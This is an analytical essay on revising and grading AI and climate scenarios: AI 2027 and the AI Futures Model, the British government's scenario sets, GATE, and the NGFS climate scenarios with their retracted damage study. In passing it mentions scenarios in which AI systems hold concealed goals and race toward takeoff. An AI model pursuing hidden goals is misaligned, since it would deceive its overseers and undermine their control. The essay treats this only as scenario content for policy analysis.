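The workshops' effect is harder to judge, because the Office says departments have used the first set but doesn't name a department, policy or changed decision. A short record of the original draft, the weakness a workshop found and the resulting change would be much better evidence.

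### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes a stricter test and gives an example of a changed plan. Anyone proposing a policy has to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. They also have to ask whether the scenario's world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. If a company in the scenario could gain a large advantage by breaking the rules, they have to explain why it doesn't.

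The project used the method on its own plan, in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing this out, the team realised that a robust agreement would need technology to verify compliance, much of which didn't exist. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop this technology, and changed its policy priorities. The same people wrote the policy and the test, so this is weaker evidence than an outside review, but it does show that the method can find gaps in a plan.

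The post gives retraining as an example of a bad proposal. Past automation created new jobs for displaced workers, but a general, human-level AI could eventually do the new jobs too. The post also questions how many manual jobs could absorb office workers, and how long automated researchers would take to solve robotics. This criticism is strong if AI becomes that capable and employers can use it freely, but in Slow Burn, plenty of jobs remain that people could train for.

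Scenario scrutiny therefore tests a policy and a view of the future together. The post acknowledges this in its discussion of legal liability for AI developers. In AI 2027, liability does little to stop a company from continuing with a dangerous system when a Chinese rival is two months behind, but it could work well in a future where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The post treats a plausible story in which a policy succeeds as a minimum requirement, and a policy that meets it may still be bad. Scenario planning, as the British government practises it, aims more broadly to explore many contingencies.

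One commenter rejected the equilibrium test because political leaders often act on impulse, and gave US tariffs as an example. The post already partly addresses this objection by allowing actors to behave irrationally as long as the author explains why. That rule is sensible, but the test is not very demanding if a policy passes only because every leader acts rationally.

### Scenarios as conditions for economic forecasts

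For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups how much work AI would leave for people: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with exceptionally accurate records, and the general public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study as a working paper. Its authors include staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, and the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) funded it.

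Respondents first forecast economic growth, labour force participation and other measures for 2030 and 2050, taking into account everything they expected to happen. They then repeated the forecasts for three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid, and estimated the probability of each scenario. The slow scenario closely resembles LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and can write a prize-worthy book and negotiate the contract for it. Respondents were told that the scenarios describe capability and that regulation or social norms could delay adoption.

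| Forecast | Without a condition | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, all experts | 2.5% | Around 4% |
| Labour force participation in 2050, all experts | Small decline from 62%, in line with demographic change | 55% |
| Annual GDP growth, economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth in 2050, economists | Not comparable | 80% |

The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, yet most expected the economy to stay close to its historical trend. The 2.5% growth forecast is slightly higher than the usual official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and the time that earlier general-purpose technologies took to affect the economy. Even in the rapid scenario, experts attribute only about half of the fall in labour force participation,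 or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

These forecasts help explain why 71.8% of the economists support retraining, while only 37.4% support a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. If participation falls from 62% to 55% over more than two decades, most people still have jobs and retraining has a purpose. The AI Futures Project's objection assumes a much larger change. The general public supports both retraining and the broader measures.

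The paper also found that experts' disagreement about the long run comes mostly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. For example, if rapid AI raises growth from 2% to 3.5%, two economists whose probabilities for it differ by 20 percentage points will differ by only 0.3 points in their growth forecasts. If both put the chance at 20%, but one expects rapid AI to bring growth of 3% and the other 10%, their forecasts will differ by 1.4 points.

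This suggests that a finance ministry would learn more from work on adoption and growth than from another revision of the capability trajectory. However, the scenarios specify what AI can do by 2030, while the long-term forecasts run to 2050, so some of the disagreement about economic effects could be about how much AI improves in the 20 years between.

### GATE

Economists who prefer a model to a survey can use GATE, an interactive model from Epoch AI that links AI development and the economy in a loop. As *GATE* (2025) explains, one module converts investment into effective compute. A second converts that compute into automation by increasing both the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. A third calculates output, consumption and investment, and part of that investment pays for more AI.

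Users can change GATE's parameters and add extensions for investor uncertainty, the movement of workers between tasks, and the wider benefits of research. Epoch AI's documentation explains the parameters and refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind the default values. It also states that the results are conditional on the assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. It recommends GATE for studying general patterns, such as how automation and investment reinforce each other, and describes the specific numbers as much less reliable. Some settings also cause numerical errors, so users can check a surprising result by changing the inputs slightly and seeing whether it persists.

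Default values need the same caution because they go out of date. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced an earlier website of this kind, based on a model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy. With Davidson's original settings, the model put the arrival of AI that could match humans across the board in 2040. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, it gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so a user who kept the old defaults would get a date roughly a decade later.

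### False precision

Critics worry that such tools make guesses look like science. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* calls this "mathiness" and argues that the scenario's graphs, equations and technical appendices made it look more rigorous than its methods justified. The article also repeats a calculation by the AI critic Gary Marcus that if each of eight conditions for the scenario has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 0.000000004%.

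The calculation has a similar problem, since it treats the conditions as independent, although a breakthrough in AI research would make several of them more likely at once. If the first has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 1%. The broader complaint about presentation is more convincing, because a story can't easily show which parts its authors are sure of. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* notes how awkward it would be to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The post also warns that people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so authors can become overconfident in their own scenarios.

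Interactive models give dates to the month, which can lead people to read meaning into small differences. One reader of the August update asked why Kokotajlo's probability of AI that matches top human experts by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. Another replied that the change meant nothing. The first reader also noticed that the same settings gave November 2027 for the Automated Coder on one page of the website and October 2027 on another. Neither difference matters, because plausible values for present uplift move the simple formula's result by 20 months.

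The sliders can also correct this impression, because anyone who moves them sees how far the dates shift. The risk is greatest for people who copy a default result into a report. They would do better to give a range, round the dates to the nearest half-year and say which input affects them most.

Sliders only cover the uncertainties that a model's builders thought to include. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to retrain its systems after finding a better algorithm. Adding it made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower. A user of the earlier version could have tried every setting on the website without discovering the omission.

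## How scenarios are revised

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its model, which made every result users had saved from the earlier version out of date. All issuers face this problem, and they handle it very differently. The Government Office for Science rewrote its whole set in 2026, while the AI Futures Project tries to re-estimate its dates every quarter. The International AI Safety Report, which assesses evidence rather than presenting its own scenarios, has supplements between its annual editions. Climate scenarios have a longer history of revision, especially those of the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors that has published five generations of them since 2020.

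| Issuer | What prompts a revision | What the issuer redoes | What stays fixed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Large changes in AI, investment and geopolitics | All the evidence and narratives | The method and the end date of 2030 | Long gaps, and scores that readers can't compare |
| AI Futures Project | A quarterly plan, and errors that people find | Parameters, sometimes the model | Most milestones | Staff time, and dates that keep changing |
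| International AI Safety Report | Developments that can't wait for the next edition | Selected topics | The main report | Readers have to combine several documents |
| NGFS | A regular cycle, now two years long | Data, policies and individual models | The framework that links the models | A year of work for several institutes |

### A full rewrite in Britain

The Government Office for Science first reviewed the five critical uncertainties from 2023 and decided that they still broadly covered what mattered. It made some adjustments in response to peer reviewers' comments. Labour displacement, previously part of the adoption uncertainty, became a separate one, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. The Office also moved constraints on AI development from the access uncertainty to the capability uncertainty. It then rewrote the evidence for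 every uncertainty, using desk research, workshops and peer review, and wrote new narratives to match.

An annex compares the two editions scenario by scenario:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Changed scores | The Office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access 1 to 2; adoption 2 to 1 | Open models would stay fairly accessible; adoption should be the lowest plausible |
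| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability 3 to 1 | The scenario shows a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption 3 to 5 | Mass displacement requires many firms to adopt AI |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety 4 to 1; cooperation 2 to 1 | Another scenario merged into it; the AI race is a main theme |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | None listed | It overlapped with AI on a Knife Edge |
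| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

The reasons given for the six changed scores concern what each scenario is for and whether it makes sense, and none is a new measurement. Take-Off now includes the themes of Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1 on safety, so Take-Off's drop from 4 to 1 doesn't necessarily mean that the official view of advanced AI has become much gloomier. Four of the six changes are also on axes whose content changed. For example, the old adoption score of 3 for AI Disrupts the Workforce included effects on jobs, while the new score of 5 for Transformation Economy doesn't, so the difference doesn't measure a rise in adoption.

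The annex is still useful for seeing which scenario replaced the one a department worked with. A team that tested a policy against Unpredictable Advanced AI in 2025 now has to use Take-Off, which also includes an arms race and concealed goals in AI systems. The annex would be more useful if the old edition were dated consistently. The contents page dates it to April 2024, the annex heading to April 2025 and the table to January 2024.

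Keeping the end date at 2030 also shortened the period the scenarios cover, from seven years in the first edition to four in the second. This leaves less time for a slowdown to happen or a breakthrough to spread. In Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028. The Office deliberately describes outcomes in 2030 instead of tracking individual models, so the scenarios stay current longer and are less affected by minor news.

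### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts for the Automated Coder both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the AI 2027 models had. Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved these medians earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and the August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

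Lifland's April 2026 date is close to where he started. In 2025, his personal median for the superhuman coder, a similar but somewhat harder milestone, was 2030. In between, a new model pushed his date back and new evidence pulled it forward again, so comparing only the 2025 and April 2026 dates would miss both revisions.

In the April revision, the team added newly evaluated models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switched to METR's new task suite, which came with new measurements of older models. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively, partly because of that data and partly after further analysis of older results. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change was a judgement, since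 the requirement cannot yet be measured.

The AI Futures Project lists these reasons but does not say how much each contributed to the shift. A simplified calculation gives a rough split for Kokotajlo. Suppose AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, the doubling time is constant and a working year has 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 12.6 doublings away, which take 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings and reduces the total to 44 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for 6.

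If the requirement changes first, however, it accounts for 9 months and the doubling time for 16. The total is the same in either order, but the share attributed to each change differs. The full model also includes accelerating growth, so its shift was smaller, about a year and a half. Lifland's date moved by a similar amount, although the update mentions no lower requirement for him, which also suggests that the doubling time mattered more.

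Opus 4.6 influenced Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways. It supported the faster trend, and it impressed him enough that he lowered the requirement. Using the model in both ways could be legitimate, because a system may be more useful in practice than its time horizon suggests. But if Kokotajlo was impressed mainly by the long tasks it could do, he counted some of the same evidence twice.

The team also mentions supporting evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still predicted automated AI research even sooner than the team did. The team gives these predictions little weight, but argues that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

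The August update changed the model much more than the dates. Besides the new measures and the retraining time, the team removed an approximation that AI does not yet speed up progress. AI now helps enough that keeping the approximation would have made the model's date for the Automated Coder too early. Lifland also raised two estimates of research taste after seeing early results from an evaluation that P-Zero Research had not yet published, so readers couldn't check that evidence at the time.

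The meaning of the dates also changed. In August, the project decided that its forecasts would assume no deliberate slowdowns. Before then, its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters had assumed there would be none. The difference between an April median and an August median may therefore partly reflect this change in definition, as well as any change of opinion.

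Most of the errors found so far made the forecast dates for AI too early. These include the bug titotal found, the treatment of diminishing returns that Peter Johnson helped to correct, and the approximation the team removed in August. If corrections tend to move dates in one direction, a forecaster should allow for further corrections in advance. Lifland does this by setting his dates later than the model's output to account for unknown mistakes. He now makes a smaller adjustment than in 2025 because the new model has had more testing.

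A small team also does not always have time to revise its scenarios every quarter. The second-quarter update came out in August because the team was finishing another large publication, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and needed time to build and document the model changes. A quarterly schedule can therefore fail when the issuer has the most to update.

### Climate scenarios for central banks

Banks and regulators use the NGFS scenarios to estimate how climate change and climate policy could affect loans, investments and the wider economy. The NGFS published the first set in June 2020 and new versions, which it calls phases, in June 2021, September 2022, November 2023 and November 2024.

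The NGFS builds its long-term climate scenarios from separate parts, so it can replace one without rebuilding the others. Three models of energy, land use and the economy produce paths for emissions, energy use and carbon prices. Separate climate models translate emissions into warming and its local effects. A damage function then estimates how much a given change in climate reduces economic output, and a macroeconomic model calculates the effects on variables such as inflation and interest rates. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) explains the assumptions behind each part.

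Phase IV, for example, added droughts and heatwaves to the floods and cyclones already covered. It also dropped machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air, after users commented on the scenarios' reliance on carbon capture. Phase V added climate policies up to March 2024 and a new version of the growth and population projections that climate researchers share. It kept the underlying story of middling growth and moderate inequality.

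Some revisions happen simply because time passes. The NGFS net-zero scenario keeps its target year of 2050, so each new phase leaves less time to reach it. ABN AMRO's *New NGFS scenarios* describes the transition in Phase V as more disruptive than in the previous year's scenarios, with higher carbon prices in the net-zero scenario. The British AI scenarios have the same problem with 2030, which is much closer.

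The first five phases of the NGFS scenarios came out 12 to 15 months apart. The NGFS has since moved to a two-year cycle, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*, a project page from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, one of the institutes that build the scenarios. The institutes spent 2025 making the data easier to use and simplifying the production process. The next phase is due at the end of 2026 and had not appeared by late October. The Potsdam institute's share of the work is a year-long project funded by the ClimateWorks Foundation and, according to PIK's *NGFS VI (BdF)*, the French central bank. A two-year interval is reasonable for climate scenarios, but AI's time horizon would double six times in that period if it doubled every four months.

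The NGFS also warns users against reading too much into its numbers. In its answers to common questions, it declines to say which scenario is most likely, because probabilities could give "a false sense of certainty". In a note on using the scenarios, the NGFS (2024) tells users to adapt them to their own purposes and not to rely on them alone for a cost-benefit analysis of climate action. The scenarios leave out tipping points, migration and some physical damage, so the true losses could be larger than estimated. More than half of the financial authorities in a 2022 survey had adjusted the scenarios themselves.

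The same note claims "clear evidence" that an early, orderly transition is the best way to minimise climate risks and losses. That may well be true, but it's close to the kind of conclusion the guidance tells users not to draw from the scenarios alone. Publishers of AI scenarios who warn against treating them as forecasts should check that their own summaries follow that advice.

### The withdrawn study behind Phase V

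The main change in Phase V was a new damage function from a paper in *Nature* by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz. They compared past weather with economic output in 1,660 regions of 83 countries. Besides average temperature, they included how much temperature varies, annual rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. They also let the effects of a bad year persist for several years without becoming permanent. With this function, the estimated global loss from gradual climate change by 2050 was two to three times as high as in the previous phase.

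In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. One showed that the results were sensitive to removing Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained inaccuracies. The other argued that the paper had underestimated the uncertainty. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so the 1,660 regions provide much less evidence than 1,660 independent ones would.

The NGFS put a warning on its website the same month. In one version of the notice, the NGFS (2024) told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results", though the new version still had to go through peer review. Passing this on was risky because the assessment came from the people under criticism. *Nature* published the paper's retraction on 3 December. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the journal considered the problems too serious for a correction.

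On the day of the retraction, the NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account and promised an updated method in the next phase and a new independent scientific advisory committee. An outside committee seems sensible because all three of the paper's authors worked at the Potsdam institute, which also helps build the scenarios. The NGFS left the Phase V estimates online with a warning and did not reissue them with the older function. Users who needed a usable damage estimate faced a wait of about a year.

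Its list of affected results was much better. Ju and colleagues had already named the variables that depended on the paper and given their database labels. A bank that used only energy prices and policy costs could continue without changes, as could users of the short-term scenarios, which the NGFS added in 2025 and which don't use the paper. Nobody could draw up such a list for AI 2027 after OpenAI disowned one of the benchmarks used for that scenario's doubling time.

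Several damage functions would have helped more. The first phase had three, but the NGFS cut them to one in Phase II because each extra function required another full set of model runs. This made the scenarios simpler to produce and use, but left Phase V with no alternative when the paper failed. The AI Futures Project has instead added measures, using uplift and revenue as well as the time horizon.

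### Supplements between editions

A supplement updates only part of a document. The first Key Update to the International AI Safety Report, published in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The next full edition came out in February 2026.

Revising one part at a time works well for an assessment of evidence, where a new chapter on capabilities can stand next to an old chapter on another topic, but it is harder for a scenario. If an issuer raises the baseline time horizon from 2 to 12 hours but leaves the story alone, characters in 2028 may be surprised by a system that readers already use. The issuer can update a table of measurements this way, but eventually has to rewrite the narrative.

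Phase V shows how a scenario set can end up with parts from different updates. Its estimates of losses from individual disasters still came from Phase IV. Ju and colleagues point out that the NGFS's partners substantially improved their drought and heat indicators in 2025 but didn't rerun the macroeconomic model with them. A user of the current set could therefore combine long-term damage from Phase V, disaster losses from Phase IV and heat data from 2025.

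A change in one part of a scenario can also alter how people should use another. The Phase V damage function covered extreme rainfall and other effects that overlap with the separate disaster estimates, so the NGFS advised users not to simply add the two kinds of loss. Someone who put the new numbers into an old spreadsheet that adds them could count some of the damage twice.

### What a change record should contain

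These cases suggest what an issuer should write down whenever it revises a scenario. Most of it takes little time if the people making the changes record them as they go:

- The old and new editions, with their dates and evidence cut-offs. Readers of the British annex shouldn't have to guess which report it means by "January 2024".
- Every changed value, with the old one next to it. For Kokotajlo's requirement, this would be "three years to one year, 80% time horizon".
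- The reason for each change, sorted into new data, a re-measurement of old data, a change to the model, a change of judgement or a new definition. A change can have several reasons, as the faster doubling time did.
- The effect of each change on the main results, and the order in which the issuer made them. Where the order matters a lot, the issuer can give the effect both ways.
- The results that a change affects and those it leaves alone, which the NGFS did well after the criticism of the damage study.
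- Whatever the issuer did not update, such as the main input data behind the August version of the AI Futures Model.
- Any new instructions for use, and a link to the previous edition.

Issuers also need to label old guidance. The NGFS still offers a 2020 introduction to scenario analysis on its website, but clearly labels it as belonging to the first set of scenarios, not the current one. However, in March 2026 its FAQ page still presented the Phase V damage function without mentioning the retraction three months earlier, so a user who started there could miss the warning. An issuer has to update every page that people use, and a complete list of affected results makes those pages easier to find.

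Nobody can usefully list every changed sentence in a narrative. The Government Office for Science names each scenario's predecessor and explains the main differences, which is a good substitute for a full record. It could add one line per scenario on how new evidence changed the story, which readers of the existing annex have to work out themselves.

### Revision triggered by events

Jackson and colleagues argue that AI risk models need institutions able to maintain and update them, and participants in their workshop wanted new evidence to trigger revisions. One method they discuss, the Bayesian network, can make such revisions almost automatically. It is a diagram of linked probabilities, in which each estimate depends on others. When a benchmark result or an incident changes one estimate, the mathematics determines how far the linked estimates should move. However, experts struggle to give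 well-calibrated starting probabilities for so many links.

A set of narratives needs a simpler rule. For example, its issuer could promise a review whenever the best measured time horizon passes the value that the slowest scenario gives for 2030. The OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, gives four hours, so METR's February 2026 estimate would have triggered a review within weeks or months of the scenario's publication.

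Measurement error complicates this. METR's 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so an issuer that wants to avoid false alarms might require the lower end to pass the limit. Whether it does depends on the version of METR's task suite. The OECD based its four-hour limit on the old suite, and 5.3 hours exceeds that limit. With the re-measured value for GPT-5, 214 minutes, one more doubling puts the limit at about seven hours, and the stricter rule no longer triggers a review. A rule therefore has to specify the version of the measure and what happens when that version changes. It also needs a replacement measure ready, because a benchmark that has reached its ceiling can't trigger a review.

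Other events can justify revising a scenario without any new measurement. A measure the scenario relies on may turn out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did in February 2026. A condition of the scenario may fail, for instance because developers pause training. These events are easier to recognise than a small change in a trend, and an issuer can list them in advance.

Publishers can respond to criticism or new evidence without issuing a new edition. When critics attacked the damage study that the NGFS relied on, the NGFS posted a warning within the month, and it issued a statement on the day the study was retracted. A publisher of AI scenarios could post a similar notice within days, replace a baseline figure within a few weeks, and rewrite the narratives in a regular edition. Users would soon know what not to rely on, and the writers wouldn't have to start again after every new AI model.

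Event triggers can't fully replace scheduled reviews, because a slowdown may not produce an event. If time horizons stopped growing, no threshold would be crossed, so rules like the one above would never prompt a review, even though the faster scenarios would become less plausible every month. A yearly review would catch the slowdown and make it harder for an issuer to quietly ignore a trigger that is embarrassing or expensive to act on.

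### Does frequent revision make a scenario unreliable?

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast date several years later in December and 18 months earlier in April. A sceptic might conclude that it doesn't know what it's talking about. The project subtitled its April post "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and argues that a forecaster who learns from evidence should sometimes move the date later and sometimes earlier.

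A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might give next month, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who says 40% today but fully expects to say 60% next month should say 60% now. A long series of changes in one direction is therefore a bad sign, because it suggests the forecaster could have predicted the later ones.

Random guesses also move in both directions, so the size of the changes provides a further test. If nobody can predict the direction of the changes, their squares add up, on average, to no more than p₀ × (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 40%, this limit is 0.24, which is equivalent to six moves of 20 percentage points before the answer is known. A forecaster who regularly exceeds the limit is overreacting to news.

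Corrections to the AI 2027 model in 2025 lowered its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%. Counted as one revision, the square of that change is about a quarter of the total squared movement expected of a rational forecast that starts at 55%. That isn't alarming in itself, but the change came from fixing the model, not from new evidence about AI. The expected total is also only an average, so a single forecast can exceed it because something very surprising happened. Too few revisions have been published to tell whether the project's forecasters overreact.

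The reply about both directions does not help people who need to compare results. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists regulators that built climate stress tests on different phases. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used Phase II, Singapore's regulator used Phase III, and those in Hong Kong and Japan used Phase IV. If banks in Hong Kong show larger losses than banks in Britain, the cause could be the banks, the climate risks or the edition of the scenarios. Two British departments that used different editions of the AI scenarios would have the same difficulty comparing their results, although the Office wants its scenarios to be a common baseline.

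Stable editions are useful to regulators running tests, but that is a weak reason to leave known errors uncorrected. A regulator can finish a test on the edition it started with, then rerun one part on the new edition to see how much difference the revision makes. The issuer can help by keeping the old data online. Forecasts also need a public history. The AI Futures Project provides one by plotting how its members' forecast dates have changed, so readers can see how often the forecasters changed their minds and by how much, which a single current date would not show.

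## Checking scenarios against events

A plot of past forecasts shows how often the forecasters changed their minds, but not whether they were right. Checking that requires comparing the published text with events, and how much the comparison reveals depends on the scenario's form. AI 2027 contains dates and numbers, so anyone can grade it point by point. A single event can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong, but a scoring rule can measure how good a forecaster's probabilities are. The British and OECD sets have no probabilities and describe little before 2030, so readers can only test whether events stay within the range of futures they cover.

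### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) stated in *AI 2027* that their goal was predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers that readers could check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the first results, from February 2026. The team's main measure is the pace ratio, which is the time AI takes to reach a given level in the scenario divided by the time it took in reality. In AI 2027, for example, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, a little over two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which gives a ratio of roughly 40%.

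| Metric | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon (80% success) | On course for a superhuman coder in March 2027 | Slightly ahead of that course | 104% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Roughly 40% |
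| Speed-up of AI software research | Rises through 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the scenario began | Far behind |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly as predicted, but perhaps no larger training run since February 2025 | Mostly on pace |

The 104% figure comes from comparing METR's measurements with a central path from the team's 2025 model. The ratio is only 66% when the measurements are compared with the faulty curve the team had shared publicly. Readers will think progress has been slow if they remember that graph, but on time if they ran the model.

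The February grade covers 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Their mean score is 75% and their median is 84%. If the seven computing predictions averaged 95%, for instance, the other eight must have averaged about 58%. The team didn't want computing power to count for nearly half of the result, so it combined the predictions by category. This gave 58% to 66%, and the team reported about 65%. Weighting by category seems right, because computing power is an input and the uncertainty is mostly about what capability it produces. But the reported figure then depends on how the predictions are sorted into categories.

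The grade rose during the year. In a July note added to the February post, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the pace at about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of newer data. In August, the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it combined them.

The team also graded the story itself and found most of the 2025 part on schedule. As it predicted, agents that use a computer like a personal assistant struggled to find many users, and coding agents took off. But the story overstated the leading company's lead over its rivals, putting it at three to nine months, while the AI Futures Project estimated zero to two months among the top American companies. A reader pointed out that the team hadn't said which company was ahead, so nobody can check the estimate.

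The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring chips. The AI Futures Project concluded in August that this generally hadn't happened. The best Chinese models were about seven months behind on the ECI, close to the six months in the scenario. AI 2027 also described its leading company as well protected against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The team doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are that well protected, because they aren't yet secure against current AI agents.

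Some claims can't be graded. One commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. This is a serious gap because the ending of AI 2027 depends on the AI systems' goals as well as their capabilities.

### From a pace ratio to a date

A pace ratio turns into a date with one formula:

arrival = start + (scenario interval ÷ pace ratio)

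In a footnote to its August update, the AI Futures Project counts from 2025.25, the beginning of April 2025, and places the Automated Coder at the beginning of 2027, 21 months later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months of progress take 28 months and end at the start of August 2027. At 60%, they take 35 months and end at the start of March 2028. The team's results, "mid-2027" and "early 2028", are correct, although August is slightly late for "mid-2027".

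The choice of scenario date affects the result more than the rounding does. For the time horizon, the team used a path that leads to a superhuman coder in March 2027. That milestone is somewhat harder than the Automated Coder, so the two dates can both be right. Using the wrong one in the formula puts the result off by two to three months.

| Pace ratio | Arrival if the scenario date is January 2027 | Arrival if it is March 2027 |
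|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |

The February and August results are closer than they look. In February the AI Futures Project first applied the 65% and got a takeoff (the period from full coding automation to superintelligence) from late 2027 to mid-2029. It then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, which moved the takeoff to mid-2028 to mid-2030. The August formula omits this correction. The start of takeoff therefore appears to have moved a year earlier, from mid-2028 to mid-2027, but without the correction in either result it moved only four months, from December to August 2027.

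The formula also assumes that the ratio stays constant, but the team's own forecasts show that its members don't expect it to. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. By mid-August 2026, a world moving at 75% of the scenario's pace had covered about 12 of the scenario's 21 months. It would have to slow to just under 60% to cover the rest by Kokotajlo's date, and to about 20% to do so by Lifland's.

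Lifland's position is consistent because progress in AI 2027 speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. More changes in the months before the Automated Coder than in the months after publication, so a ratio measured in the early, slower period is weak evidence about the later, faster one.

A ratio below 100% doesn't mean the team was overconfident either. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, not the median. Someone whose median was a year later than the scenario should have expected a pace of 21 ÷ 33, or 64%, which is almost exactly the February grade.

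### How far to trust the grade

AI 2027's writers also chose the metrics for grading it, estimated the outcomes and decided how to combine them. They publish a spreadsheet of the individual predictions, which helps, and some of their choices lowered the grade. But three of the choices deserve a closer look.

For the August result, the team dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 computing predictions. It also skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little data. Dropping a benchmark that had lagged badly probably raised the average, while dropping computing predictions that were mostly on pace probably lowered it. The net effect is hard to judge from outside, but the team could have shown it by reporting the August result with and without the dropped predictions.

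A better reason to drop SWE-bench Verified was that OpenAI's audit had found faulty tests in at least 82 of its 500 problems. A model that failed only those 82 would score 83.6%. To reach the 85% that AI 2027 predicted, it would have to pass some of the faulty tests, by luck or because it had seen the answers in training. The prediction was still too high, but the faulty tests account for part of the error.

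Another choice concerns AI's speed-up of software research, where the team revised the starting point after publication. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains that the team assumed too high a speed-up for early 2025 because the scenario came out before METR's first trial of AI coding tools, in which developers took longer when they could use AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the speed-up rises from 1.1 to 1.3 over the year in the scenario but from 1.0 to 1.1 in reality. Measured by dates, the pace is zero, because the real figure has only just reached the scenario's starting point. Measured by the gain, it is 0.1 out of 0.2, or 50%. The reply calls the grade "arguably" too harsh for this reason. That seems fair about the pace of growth, though AI was still contributing less than in the scenario.

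The AI Futures Project's largest error in August was on public salience, meaning how much attention ordinary people pay to AI. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, although the team thinks AI is much more prominent than a year ago and wonders whether it picked a poor measure. It was right to keep the survey, because a team that replaced every measure it disliked would soon be grading its own impressions. It is less clear why salience belongs in the same average as the other measures. Public attention may influence regulation, but it hardly changes how soon an AI system can write software. Removing salience from the average would raise the pace ratio and bring the date forward.

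There is a good case for giving more weight to the research speed-up, which would have the opposite effect. The Automated Coder is defined by how well AI does a company's coding, and that is much closer to the research speed-up than to OpenAI's valuation. If a milestone requires several things to be in place, it arrives only when the slowest one is ready, so averaging over all of them gives too early a date.

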